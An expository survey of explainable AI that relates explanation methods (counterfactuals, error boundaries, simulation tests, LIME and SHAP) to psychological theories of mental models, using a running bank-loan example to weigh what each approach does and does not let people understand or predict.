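# Explainable AI and People's Mental Models of Machine Systems: Aims, Evidence and Limits

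## What explainable AI is and what a mental model is

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods for explaining to people why a machine-learning model behaves as it does. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, so even its makers often cannot say why it gave a particular output. People want explanations to debug models, comply with the law and win over customers. One of the field's main aims is to give people a picture of the system that is accurate enough for them to predict what it will do next. Psychologists call such a picture a mental model.

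A bank might train a model on its past loans. The model takes in an applicant's income, time in the current job, the amount requested and many other facts, and returns a score. The bank refuses the loan if the score is below a certain level, and one applicant is refused.

She mostly wants to know what would have to change. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two answers she might get. One is a ranking of the hundred most important features, which are the separate facts that go into the model. The ranking may be true, but she can do nothing with it. The other answer is that 200 dollars more in income would have been enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, which names a small change to the input that would have changed the output.

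The loan officer has to justify the refusal to the applicant and decide whether the model got her case wrong, so he needs some sense of which kinds of applicant it handles badly. The developer is looking for faults she can repair, such as a feature the model should not be using or a gap in the training data. The bank has its own interests. If it tells the applicant that an income above 3,000 dollars would have got her the loan, it reveals its threshold. It could instead tell her that she needs a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan, without disclosing that the same application from a man would have passed. Martens and colleagues use both cases to show how an explanation can be true of the model and still do harm.

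Her question is also ambiguous, because she could be asking why the system denied her credit or why she is not creditworthy. The answers can differ, since a model can predict repayment well from features that merely correlate with it. XAI methods answer the first question, but an applicant may well take the answer as a judgment of her finances.

### Why people call trained models black boxes

A small example from Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, shows where the difficulty starts. Suppose a model predicts the rent $y$ of an apartment from its area $x_1$ and its number of bedrooms $x_2$:

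$$y = 2.1x_1 + 0.6x_2 + 500$$

Anyone can see that rent goes up with area, and by how much. Now put two intermediate quantities, which engineers call latent features, between the input and the rent:

$$z_1 = 0.4x_1 + 0.8x_2 - 232, \qquad z_2 = 1.4x_1 + 2.8x_2 - 500$$

$$y' = 0.2z_1 - 0.4z_2 - 125$$

Substituting the first two formulas into the third gives $y' = -0.48x_1 - 0.96x_2 + 28.6$, so the rent now goes down as area goes up. That is absurd (the coefficients are only there for illustration), but hardly anyone would notice it from the three formulas. Here the formulas can be combined into a single short one, because a linear function of linear functions is also linear. A deep neural network can't be simplified this way, because it applies a non-linear function between one layer and the next. It may also have thousands or millions of latent features, where the example has two.

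A model can be a black box in this sense even if it is not secret. The bank's developer can print out every number in the network, but she has no description of it short enough for a person to use. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make the term relative to the observer. A model that is a glass box to one group, whether developers, domain experts or lay users, may be a black box to another.

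### What a mental model is

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. According to *What are mental models?*, an introduction to the psychological theory, most cognitive scientists still assumed until 1983 that people reason by the laws of symbolic logic. Two books titled *Mental Models* came out that year. Johnson-Laird (1983) proposed a general theory in which both reasoning and understanding language rest on such models. Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens edited the other book, a collection whose chapters, Anderson, Howe and Tolmie note, cover particular subjects such as heat, electricity and falling objects. XAI researchers still draw on Johnson-Laird. Martens and colleagues, for example, quote his remark that to understand something is to have "a working model of the phenomenon in your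 mind".

For machines, the more useful source is *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a chapter in the Gentner and Stevens collection by Donald Norman, who studied how people use everyday devices. Norman distinguishes the device itself from the conceptual model, which is the accurate and complete account that an engineer or teacher devises, and from the mental model, which is what the user has in her head. The mental model need not be technically accurate, and usually is not, but it must be functional and have predictive power, by which Norman means that a person can "run" it in her mind to find out what the device will do. A mental model, then, is a person's internal picture of a system, used to predict what the system will do, and it may leave out how the system works inside.

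Norman watched people do arithmetic on pocket calculators while they thought aloud. They pressed the clear button before every new problem, usually several times, on all three kinds of calculator he gave them, although only one kind needed clearing. They also pressed ENTER more often than necessary, and one of them called the habit a superstition. Norman thought the behaviour quite sensible, since a single rule that works on every calculator saves a person from remembering which machine needs what. But the same people were unsure what each button cleared, and one balked at pressing clear halfway through a calculation when the problem required it. Their models worked for routine use but failed when something unusual came up. Norman concluded from observations like these that mental models are incomplete, that people forget parts of them and confuse similar devices, and that people's ability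 to run them is severely limited. Anyone trying to give a loan officer an accurate picture of a neural network has to work within those limits.

In a later book, *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman gives a well-known example. His refrigerator had a freezer compartment and a fresh-food compartment, with one control labelled "freezer" and another labelled "refrigerator". It had only one thermostat and one cooling unit. One control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so turning either control changed both temperatures. But an owner would naturally conclude from the labels that each control set the temperature of its own compartment. If the freezer was too cold and the fresh food was just right, the owner would turn the freezer control and change the fresh-food temperature as well. The owner could correct this picture by learning one fact about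 how the controls relate to the temperatures, without knowing anything about refrigerants or compressors.

A false mental model does not fully explain the difficulty in Norman's refrigerator example. Norman was convinced that he had the correct model, but he still could not set the temperatures because he had no way to find out which control did which job, and each adjustment took twenty-four hours to show its effect. A critic writing for Essence of Software, a website on software design, argues that the fault must lie in the mechanism. Relabelling the controls "overall coldness" and "fridge/freezer ratio" would arguably remove the false model, but the refrigerator would be as hard to regulate as before. The critic thinks the household thermostat makes Norman's point better. Many people turn the dial all the way up to heat a room faster, but the dial only sets the temperature at which the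 heating stops. Once they know this, they can use it properly.

This seems right, and it applies to the bank. A correct mental model helps the person who can act on it. The loan officer can overrule a score he has learned to distrust, and the developer can retrain the scoring model. But an applicant who fully understands a bad scoring model is still scored by it.

### The vocabulary of explanations

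Researchers in explainable AI use "explanation" to mean any account given to a person of why a model gave an output or behaves as it does. Interpretability is how well a person can understand a model, though authors disagree on what this requires.

If the bank's model is a neural network, the bank can keep it unchanged and run a separate procedure to produce reasons for the network's outputs, called post-hoc explanations. Martens and colleagues see some irony in answering the complexity of one algorithm by adding another. The bank could also replace the network with an interpretable-by-design model, which is simple or structured enough for a person to follow its computation directly, such as a short table of points that the loan officer adds up by hand.

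Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output for one input, such as why the model refused a particular applicant. A global explanation describes how the model treats applicants in general. Much of the best-known work is local, and either offers counterfactuals or scores each feature's contribution to the output, as LIME and the methods built on Shapley values do.

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that her unstable employment counted against her, but the model does not use employment stability. The explanation then lacks faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes or does. Afroogh and colleagues argue that a post-hoc explanation must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because if the second, simpler model were completely faithful to the black box, people could use it instead and there would be nothing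 left to explain. This argument is strong against a simple model meant to reproduce the whole network, but much weaker against partial statements. The developer can check the claim about 200 dollars by raising the income in the application and running the model again. If the output changes, the claim is true, even if it tells people little about the rest of the network.

Simulatability is the degree to which a person can predict a model's outputs on new inputs. Researchers test it by showing people inputs and asking what the model will do with them. Faithfulness and simulatability do not always go together. A list of a hundred accurate feature scores can be faithful and still leave the reader unable to predict the model's outputs. A false explanation can also help people predict. If people with unstable employment mostly have low incomes as well, the bank's false explanation will let the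 loan officer predict most refusals correctly, but he will be wrong about an applicant with a secure job and a small salary. Norman's calculator users similarly had rules that worked well until an unusual case came up.

### From expert systems to the DARPA programme

Explanation facilities are about as old as computer systems that give advice on serious matters. MYCIN, a 1970s medical system for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could report which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis. This was comparatively easy because people had written the rules and the system only had to list the ones it used. In the 1980s Ryszard Michalski proposed that the results of machine learning should also be interpretable in natural language, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to work out what trained neural networks had learned. Martens and colleagues, who trace this early history, note that the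 term XAI is recent and that most people attribute it to a project of DARPA, the research agency of the United States Department of Defense.

DARPA launched that programme in 2016, when deep neural networks were overtaking older methods in one task after another. Druce and colleagues, who took part in it, describe its core goal as making these models usable in critical applications without sacrificing performance. Unlike most earlier work, the programme also sought explanations that users as well as developers could understand, and it required participating teams to run user studies to find out whether the explanations helped.

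Even specialists can find it hard to form a correct mental model, as Druce's own team did. They trained an agent, a program that chooses actions, to play the Atari game Amidar by reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from trial and reward. The agent played well, and would head towards an enemy and then turn into a side street at the last moment. The team wanted their software to produce explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and had the enemy not been there it would have kept going", but it produced nothing sensible. After much debugging they began to suspect the agent, so they removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player to other positions. Its score collapsed every time. The agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had no general rule about enemies for the software to explain. The team's mental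 model, in which the agent dodged enemies, had predicted its behaviour only while the game stayed unchanged.

Druce and colleagues add that reinforcement learning need not turn out this way. In another game, CoinRun, an agent trained on 10,000 variants of the environment coped with 90 per cent of new ones, and an agent trained by the method they had used for Amidar coped with 80 per cent. Even when an agent behaves consistently, users' expectations can still prevent them from understanding it. The volunteers in the final study had each played the strategy game StarCraft 2 for 50 to 100 hours, and commercial games had given them firm expectations of how a computer player behaves. The team found these mental models "impressively wrong" and hard to change. Part of the purpose of an explanation is therefore to replace the mental model a user already has.

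Researchers disagree somewhat about the programme's ultimate purpose. Afroogh and colleagues interpret its central objective as users' trust, and they judge XAI by that standard. But trust and an accurate mental model are different goals, and they conflict when a system is poor. A loan officer who understands exactly where a bad model fails ought to trust it less. Martens and colleagues list both kinds of purpose, including acceptance of a system and detection of its errors. Afroogh and colleagues think researchers have never agreed on whom XAI is for, what it should achieve or how to measure its success.

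Researchers hold five main views on those questions. Some consider an explanation successful if it helps people predict what the system will do. Others want each decision explained separately, and critics reply that single examples do not show how a system behaves in general. A fourth group starts from interpretability and studies how explanation methods relate to it. The most recent proposal is that language models should explain themselves in conversation. Researchers dispute the evidence on whether explanations help people predict a system or judge when it is wrong. They also disagree about whether the field tests its claims as an empirical discipline should.

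## The view that an explanation succeeds when people can predict the system

Some researchers judge an explanation by how well it helps people understand the system. They take a person's ability to predict what the system will do, and above all where it will go wrong, as the best evidence of that understanding. For example, a bank's loan officer gains little from an explanation of a network's scores if he still can't tell which scores to distrust, even if the explanation satisfies him and accurately describes the network's calculations.

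Psychologists held a version of this view long before machine learning. Fritz Heider, who pioneered the study of how people explain behaviour, thought that people look for explanations to form a stable model of someone or something, which they can use for prediction and control. Miller (2017) takes up this idea in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 250 social science publications on explanation. He argues that the main function of explanation is learning, and notes that people tend to ask about things they did not expect. A surprise suggests that the person's mental model made a wrong prediction, so a good answer should correct the model.

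Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that a system needs explaining when nobody can fully specify what it should do. Other systems, such as a machine that sorts letters by postal code, can go unexplained because their mistakes have minor consequences or because people have thoroughly validated their behaviour in practice. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the lack of a full specification "incompleteness" and distinguish it from uncertainty. An engineer can quantify the uncertainty in a missile's estimated position and include it in calculations, but a bank cannot list in advance, and so cannot test for, every kind of discrimination its model might have learned from old loans. A person with a good mental model of the system may notice a fault that nobody thought to test for.

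Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) hypothesize in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that good explanations that satisfy users help them build a good mental model, which in turn lets them trust the system to the right degree and perform well with it. They add that no one should assume that good performance and a good mental model go together.

### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied whether people do better with an AI system once they know when it fails. Their central concept is the error boundary, which separates the inputs a system gets right from those it gets wrong. If $h(x)$ is the system's output for input $x$, the error boundary is a function

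$$f : (x, h(x)) \to \{T, F\}$$

that returns true when the output is correct. This differs from the decision boundary, which separates the inputs that get one output from those that get another. A loan officer could know the decision boundary exactly, say that the model refuses everyone with an income below 3,000 dollars, and have no idea which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

Bansal and colleagues give the example of a classifier that advises a doctor on whether to place a patient in a costly outpatient programme. Suppose the classifier is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and right about everyone else. A doctor who knows this can override it for those patients and accept its advice for the rest, while one who doesn't will sometimes follow bad advice and sometimes reject good.

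In the experiment, paid online workers played a game in which they judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI adviser called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. A worker earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. The worker could instead press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could not learn the task itself and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

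Under these payoffs, accuracy alone is not enough. If Marvin is right 80 per cent of the time, a worker who always accepts his recommendations earns an average of $0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 16 = 0$ cents per object, the same as if she ignored him. A worker who knows the error boundary accepts only the correct recommendations and earns an average of $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$ cents per object.

On average, the workers learned, but not smoothly. In one worker's game, Marvin failed on all small circles. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, then made another mistake on a red one before working out that colour was irrelevant. Workers earned more on average when one condition described the errors (such as red and square) than when there were two (red and square, or small and circle). They generally earned less as the number of visible features grew.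 A developer might therefore do well to choose a slightly less accurate model if its errors follow a simple rule.

The experiment is evidence that a better mental model improves performance, but it didn't test whether explanations improve mental models. Marvin never explained anything, and the workers learned from seeing the outcome of each choice. Bansal and colleagues also discarded the results of the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, which may have removed some who tried to learn Marvin's errors and failed. The workers also had a button that revealed the correct answer, whereas a loan officer cannot look up who will repay.

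A more direct way to teach someone an error boundary is to describe it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how a system performs on particular groups of cases. If the aim is to foresee errors, the bank might help its loan officer more by telling him that the model is often wrong about self-employed applicants than by giving reasons for its scores. Someone who holds the predictive view should be satisfied with such a description, even though it leaves out why the model behaves as it does.

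### How people explain things to each other

Miller complains that most XAI researchers rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. The experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay user. He therefore collected philosophers' and psychologists' findings on everyday explanations, meaning explanations of why a particular thing happened.

Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling the event the fact and the expected alternative the foil. The question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" has many possible foils. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either. Miller applies this to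 an imaginary program that classifies pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why a picture shows a spider and not a beetle, the program only needs to mention the eight legs, because beetles have six. To explain why a picture shows a fly and not a beetle, it should mention the number of eyes, because both insects have six legs.

For anyone who judges explanations by mental models, a foil is useful because it shows where the asker's model went wrong. A loan officer who asks why the system refused this applicant when it accepted her brother has pointed to the part he does not understand. But people often leave the foil unspoken, so the system has to infer it. Some philosophers also doubt that every question has one. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, think people who ask out of plain curiosity may want the whole causal story.

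Contrastive explanations describe the difference between two outcomes. They are easily confused with counterfactual explanations, such as "an income $200 higher would have been enough." *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that the distinction blurs when only two outcomes are possible, as in a loan decision.

People also explain events selectively. A short story about a fatal car crash, used in psychology experiments, contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, yet people asked to explain the crash mention only one or two. They favour abnormal causes. For example, faulty seals seem to explain the 1986 explosion of the Challenger space shuttle, while oxygen in the atmosphere does not, although the explosion needed both. People also tend to find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless a causal explanation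 comes with it.

Finally, explanation is social, because the explainer fits what she says to what she thinks the other person already believes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) applies this idea to software that plans a robot's actions. The software compares the robot's actual model of its task with the model the user believes it to have, then gives the user the minimum information needed to reconcile the two. This is probably the most literal application of the idea that an explanation should correct a mental model.

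These findings describe the explanations people give and expect, but it does not follow that such explanations make people better at prediction. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, included in Miller's survey, people learned categories from examples. Those asked to explain the categories as they went became better at classifying new items that fitted the pattern and worse at classifying exceptions. This suggests a problem, because a system's errors may well be among the exceptions. Miller also remarks that a less likely explanation may sometimes serve better than the true cause if the aim is to persuade, but that is the wrong aim for anyone who wants users to have an accurate mental model.

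### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim's best-known proposal classifies the ways to evaluate explanations. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, a bank that wants explanations to help its loan officers catch bad refusals would give them the explanations and count how many bad refusals they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using explanations written by people as a baseline. Application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence, but it is slow and expensive. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, reports that researchers in language technology rarely did it.

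Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified task, so that lay volunteers can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations or predict the model's output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher measures a formal property of the explanation, such as how few features it mentions. This costs little, but the result is meaningful only if earlier experiments with people have shown that the property matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to match the evaluation to the claim, so that nobody claims an explanation helps doctors just because it mentions few features.

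Tests of prediction belong to the human-grounded level, so they stand in for the real task. Bansal and colleagues give some reason to think they are a good substitute, but *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) reports a contrary view from Buçinca and colleagues, who hold that neither people's ratings nor their scores on mental-model tests predict well how much an explanation improves the joint performance of a person and an AI system. They recommend measuring that performance directly.

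### How a simulation test works

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two tasks for testing whether a person can simulate a model. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In their version of counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, an output and an explanation, and says what change to the input would produce a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned these ideas into a controlled experiment with two models. One classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

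Their forward test has four phases:

1. The user studies 16 examples, each with its correct label and the model's output, but without explanations.
2. The user predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs and may not look back at the examples.
3. The user returns to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. The user predicts the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The counterfactual test has two rounds. In each, the user sees an input, its correct label, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicts the output for the edited version. Hase and Bansal preferred this to asking users to invent the edits, because it is easier to run on a large scale. Only in the second round does the user also see an explanation of the output for the original input. In both tests the measure is

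$$\text{effect of explanations} = \text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}$$

An explanation can correctly state what was sufficient for an output without showing what was necessary for it, as one item from the counterfactual test shows. The model had classified a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive. Anchor, one of the explanation methods, gave the rule that the model would very likely classify similar reviews as positive if they contained "bittersweet". The edited version changed two other words and replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule did not apply and the user could only guess the model's new output, which was negative.

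Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test questions, because some explanations give the answer away. A LIME explanation, for instance, includes an estimate of the model's output, so a user who sees one for the test input can just copy the estimate. They also measured how well users predicted the model's output after studying the same examples without explanations, since people learn a good deal from examples alone. Finally, they required an answer to every question. If users can skip questions, they answer only where an explanation happens to apply, which makes a method whose explanations cover only a few inputs look better than it is.

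The remaining control is to balance the test questions so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of yes/no questions correctly, and a user knows the true answers but nothing about the model. If the user always predicts that the model will give the true answer, he is right 90 per cent of the time and appears to understand the model well. On a balanced set of questions, the same strategy scores 50 per cent, which is chance.

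Balancing also makes learning easier to detect. Let $a$ be the share of the model's correct outputs that a user predicts, and $b$ the share of its wrong outputs. His score is $0.9a + 0.1b$ on ordinary questions and $0.5a + 0.5b$ on balanced ones. A user who knows only the true answers has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Suppose explanations teach him to foresee half of the model's errors, but also lead him to expect an error on 5 per cent of the questions the model gets right. Then $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.5$. His score rises from 90 to 90.5 per cent on ordinary questions, a gain that would be easy to miss, and from 50 to 72.5 per cent on balanced ones. When a user knows the true answers to yes/no questions, predicting the output amounts to predicting whether the model is right, so a balanced test largely measures how well he knows the error boundary. It does not measure how often he would predict correctly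 in daily work, where errors are rarer.

Hase and Bansal balanced their examples more finely, using equal numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives, so that a user who always answers "positive" also scores 50 per cent. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the output.

Hase and Bansal conclude that any improvement in the second round must come from the explanations. This seems slightly too strong, because users in the forward test study the same 16 examples twice and answer the same questions twice, and practice alone might help them. The experiment had no group that repeated both phases without explanations, which would have tested this. Some users also found it hard to remember what they had learned once the examples were out of sight, so the forward test partly measures memory. Although the design favours detecting an effect, they found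 clear gains for only a few combinations of method and task.

### Other ways to measure a mental model

A score on a simulation test can show that a person's mental model is wrong somewhere, but not what the model contains. Hoffman and colleagues list about a dozen methods for finding that out, most of them from psychology and education. Researchers can interview people or have them think aloud while they work. Both methods yield rich material, but it takes a long time to transcribe and analyse, and the quality of an interview depends heavily on the interviewer. People also overestimate how well they understand complex systems, so a confident account may be a poor guide to what they know. Asking them to explain in detail how the system works tends to correct this overestimate. Other researchers have asked people to list reasons why a system might fail, which comes closer to testing what they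 know about the error boundary.

Researchers can also ask people to diagram how they think the system works, then break the diagram into separate statements and count how many also appear in an expert's account. The count indicates how complete the person's mental model is, but not whether they can use it. In one study that Hoffman and colleagues cite, people who drew better diagrams were no better at prediction. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one method. They also recommend asking people who make predictions to give their confidence and their reasons.

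Ratings are the quickest method. Hoffman and colleagues devised a satisfaction questionnaire with statements such as "This explanation of how the [software] works has sufficient detail". In a trial, eight volunteers used it to rate explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and deliberately bad ones averaged 30. But the bad ones were sparse and contained irrelevant details as well as errors, so the trial does not show that people would mark down a fluent but false explanation. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a more specific scale of six statements about how predictable a system feels. In their experiment, explanations changed how predictable the system felt but not how accurately people predicted it.

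There is also a difficulty with marking predictions right or wrong when a system has many possible outputs. A game-playing program may rate two moves almost equally, and a player who predicts the one it narrowly rejected has understood it better than a player who predicts a blunder. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, used a measure that allows for this:

$$\text{loss in value} = \text{value of the move the program chose} - \text{value of the move the person predicted}$$

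The loss is the program's estimated value for the move it plays minus its estimated value for the move the person predicted. If the program rates three moves at 0.62, 0.61 and 0.10 and plays the first, a person who predicted the second has a loss of 0.01, and a person who predicted the third has a loss of 0.52. Marking predictions only as right or wrong would score these two people the same.

Hamid and colleagues compared two versions of the explanations for a program that played an extended form of tic-tac-toe. Each of the 69 participants made 17 predictions. Results differed noticeably between the versions on one prediction when answers were scored as right or wrong, and on six when they were scored by loss in value. Participants' comments suggested that these differences came from a list, shown in only one version, of the program's five best options for its previous move. On three of the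 six predictions, play had continued in a similar way, and choosing from the old list worked well. On the other three, the game had changed direction, and people who still relied on the list did worse than those who had never seen it. Gains and losses like these could cancel out in an overall average.

A low score on this measure may only mean that the position was easy, because even a random guess has a loss near zero when all the available moves are about equally good. A researcher also needs access to the program's estimates for the moves it did not choose.

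### Predicting without knowing why

Someone can predict a system well without understanding it. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment by Berry and Broadbent in which people ran a simulated industrial process successfully although their understanding of it was limited or even wrong. The loan officer who wrongly believes that the model uses employment stability is in a similar position. A defender of the predictive view can reply that the officer needs a harder test, with applicants who have secure jobs but small salaries. On this account, knowing why a model gives an output largely means knowing what it would do if the input were different, which counterfactual simulation measures.

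The reply works well for the loan officer and the developer, though no test can include every kind of input. It works less well for the applicant, who may deal with the bank's model only once and has little use for a forecast of what it will do to other people. To challenge the refusal, she needs to know what counted against her, so that she can show that the bank had her income wrong or used something it should not have. Even if she could predict the model's output for any set of facts, she might still not know which facts the bank had entered for her.

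Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people looking for bias or trying to learn something scientific may need to know a model's general patterns, while someone whose loan application was rejected needs the reasons for that decision. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) recommends contrastive explanations for people like the loan applicant, partly because explaining one case is simpler than explaining the whole model.

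## The view that each decision should be explained on its own

The refused applicant wants the reasons for one decision. Supporters of local explanation think a bank can often give her those reasons even when nobody can describe the whole model briefly. A network may treat debt differently at every level of income and length of employment, so a full account would need thousands of conditions. Most of those conditions don't affect someone with her income and debts. If the bank asks only how the score changes when her details change a little, the answer may be short.

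*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the idea with a model that predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can use her medical knowledge to judge whether those are good reasons, and she doesn't need to know how the model handles other patients. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for local fidelity, which means that the explanation matches the model's behaviour near the input in question. A feature that is important across all inputs may not be important near this one, and vice versa. An explanation that was faithful everywhere would also be faithful here, but they thought that finding one people could understand remained a challenge.

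The view depends on the model being simple near the input. Calculus gives some support for this, because any smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch. But that stretch may be so short that it includes no other real applicant, and the explanation would then be accurate but of little use for anyone else.

### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It approximates the model near one input with a short linear formula. "Model-agnostic" means that the procedure only sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs, so it works with any kind of model. Suppose a classifier sorts messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and someone wants to know why it put a particular message under "Atheism". LIME proceeds as follows:

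1. It represents the message as a list of words, each marked 1 for present or 0 for absent. The classifier itself may represent words in a form that nobody can read. For a picture, LIME uses patches of similar pixels instead of words.
2. It makes many altered copies of the message by removing words at random.
3. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability of "Atheism".
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
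5. It fits a linear formula that estimates those probabilities from the presence or absence of a few words. The coefficients of the words are the explanation.

In symbols, let $f$ be the model, $x$ the original input, $z$ an altered copy and $z'$ the same copy written as ones and zeros. Among a class of simple formulas, LIME looks for the formula $g$ that makes this total as small as possible:

$$L(g) + \Omega(g)$$

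where

$$L(g) = \sum_{z} w(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad w(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The term $L(g)$ adds up the formula's squared errors, and the weight $w(z)$ makes errors on close copies count for more. $D$ is the distance between a copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls as that distance grows. $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. For text, it is zero if the formula uses at most $K$ words and infinite otherwise. Solving this exactly would take too long, so LIME first picks $K$ words with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fits the coefficients of those words by least squares.

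The classifier in this example was right about 94 per cent of the messages that Ribeiro and colleagues had kept out of its training. But LIME's explanation of one message gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either religion or atheism. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the "Atheism" class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that would not carry over to other messages. This is good evidence for the local view, because an explanation of one output exposed a fault in the whole model that the accuracy figure had concealed. (Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed a way to choose representative examples for people who want to judge a model as a whole.)

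A LIME coefficient estimates how much the output would change if someone removed that word and kept most of the message. It is unclear how far this estimate applies to other messages, partly because the user of LIME chooses what counts as near the original. Suppose a bank's score rises steeply with monthly income up to 3,000 dollars and then stays flat. For an applicant who earns 2,900 dollars, income looks very important in a narrow neighbourhood but less important in a wide one that includes much of the flat stretch. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) object in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that local approximations can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when there is only one variable.

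Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. If a model labels pictures "retro" because they have a sepia tint, no list of patches can explain the label, since every patch has the tint. If the model is highly non-linear even near the input, no linear formula will fit it well, but LIME can measure the fit on its altered copies of the input, so a developer can report how good the approximation is.

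### Shapley values and SHAP

Researchers call LIME a feature attribution method because it scores each feature's contribution. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) pointed out that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number for each feature. They proposed choosing these numbers by a rule from game theory and called the result SHAP.

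The rule comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who wanted to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players who earned it. If the players join one at a time, the amount each adds to the payoff may depend on who has already joined, so the rule gives each player the average of the amounts they add over every possible order. In SHAP, the players are features, and the payoff is the difference between the output being explained and the model's average output.

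In a hypothetical case where the model uses only income and debt, the bank accepted the applicant's brother with a score of 90. The average score is 20 among all applicants, 50 among those with his income, and 30 among those with his level of debt.

| What is known about him | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Neither income nor debt | 20 |
| Income only | 50 |
| Debt only | 30 |
| Both | 90 |

If income comes first, it raises the expected score by 30 points, from 20 to 50. If it comes second, it raises the score by 60 points, from 30 to 90. The average, $(30 + 60)/2 = 45$, is the Shapley value of income. Debt adds 10 points when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is $(10 + 40)/2 = 25$. The two values add up to the full 70-point rise from 20 to 90.

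For any number of features, the value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\Big[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\Big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set of features that does not include $i$, and $f_x(S)$ is the expected output when only a person's features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. With two features, it is always one half.

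Lundberg and Lee's main argument for these numbers is a theorem that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive form that meet three conditions. The starting value and the scores must add up to the model's output. A feature that is missing from the input must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall.

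LIME generally does not meet them, as the brother's case shows. Suppose LIME works from the same four expected scores and gives a weight of 1 to his full application, a half to each copy with one feature removed and a quarter to the copy with both removed. The best-fitting formula then gives income 50 points and debt 30, and puts his score at about 87 instead of 90. Other weights would give other numbers. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb. They worked out the weights that make the same kind of regression return Shapley values, and call this version Kernel SHAP. In the example, it makes the formula give exactly 90 for the full application and 20 for the copy with both features removed, and income again gets 45 points and debt 25.

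The theorem establishes how to divide an output among features, but it doesn't show that people need such a division. The division also hides interactions between features. Income adds 30 points by itself and debt adds 10. The other 30 points of the 70-point rise appear only when the two features are combined, and the Shapley rule gives half of them to each. In a second model, whose four expected scores are 20, 65, 45 and 90, income always adds 45 points and debt always adds 25. The features don't interact in this model, yet the explanation is the same. A loan officer who sees only "income 45, debt 25" can't tell the two models apart, so he can't say what the brother's income would do for someone with larger debts.

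The scores are also relative to an average. If a model's output rises in a straight line with income, and income is unrelated to the other features, an applicant with exactly the average income gets a score of zero for income, however heavily the model relies on it.

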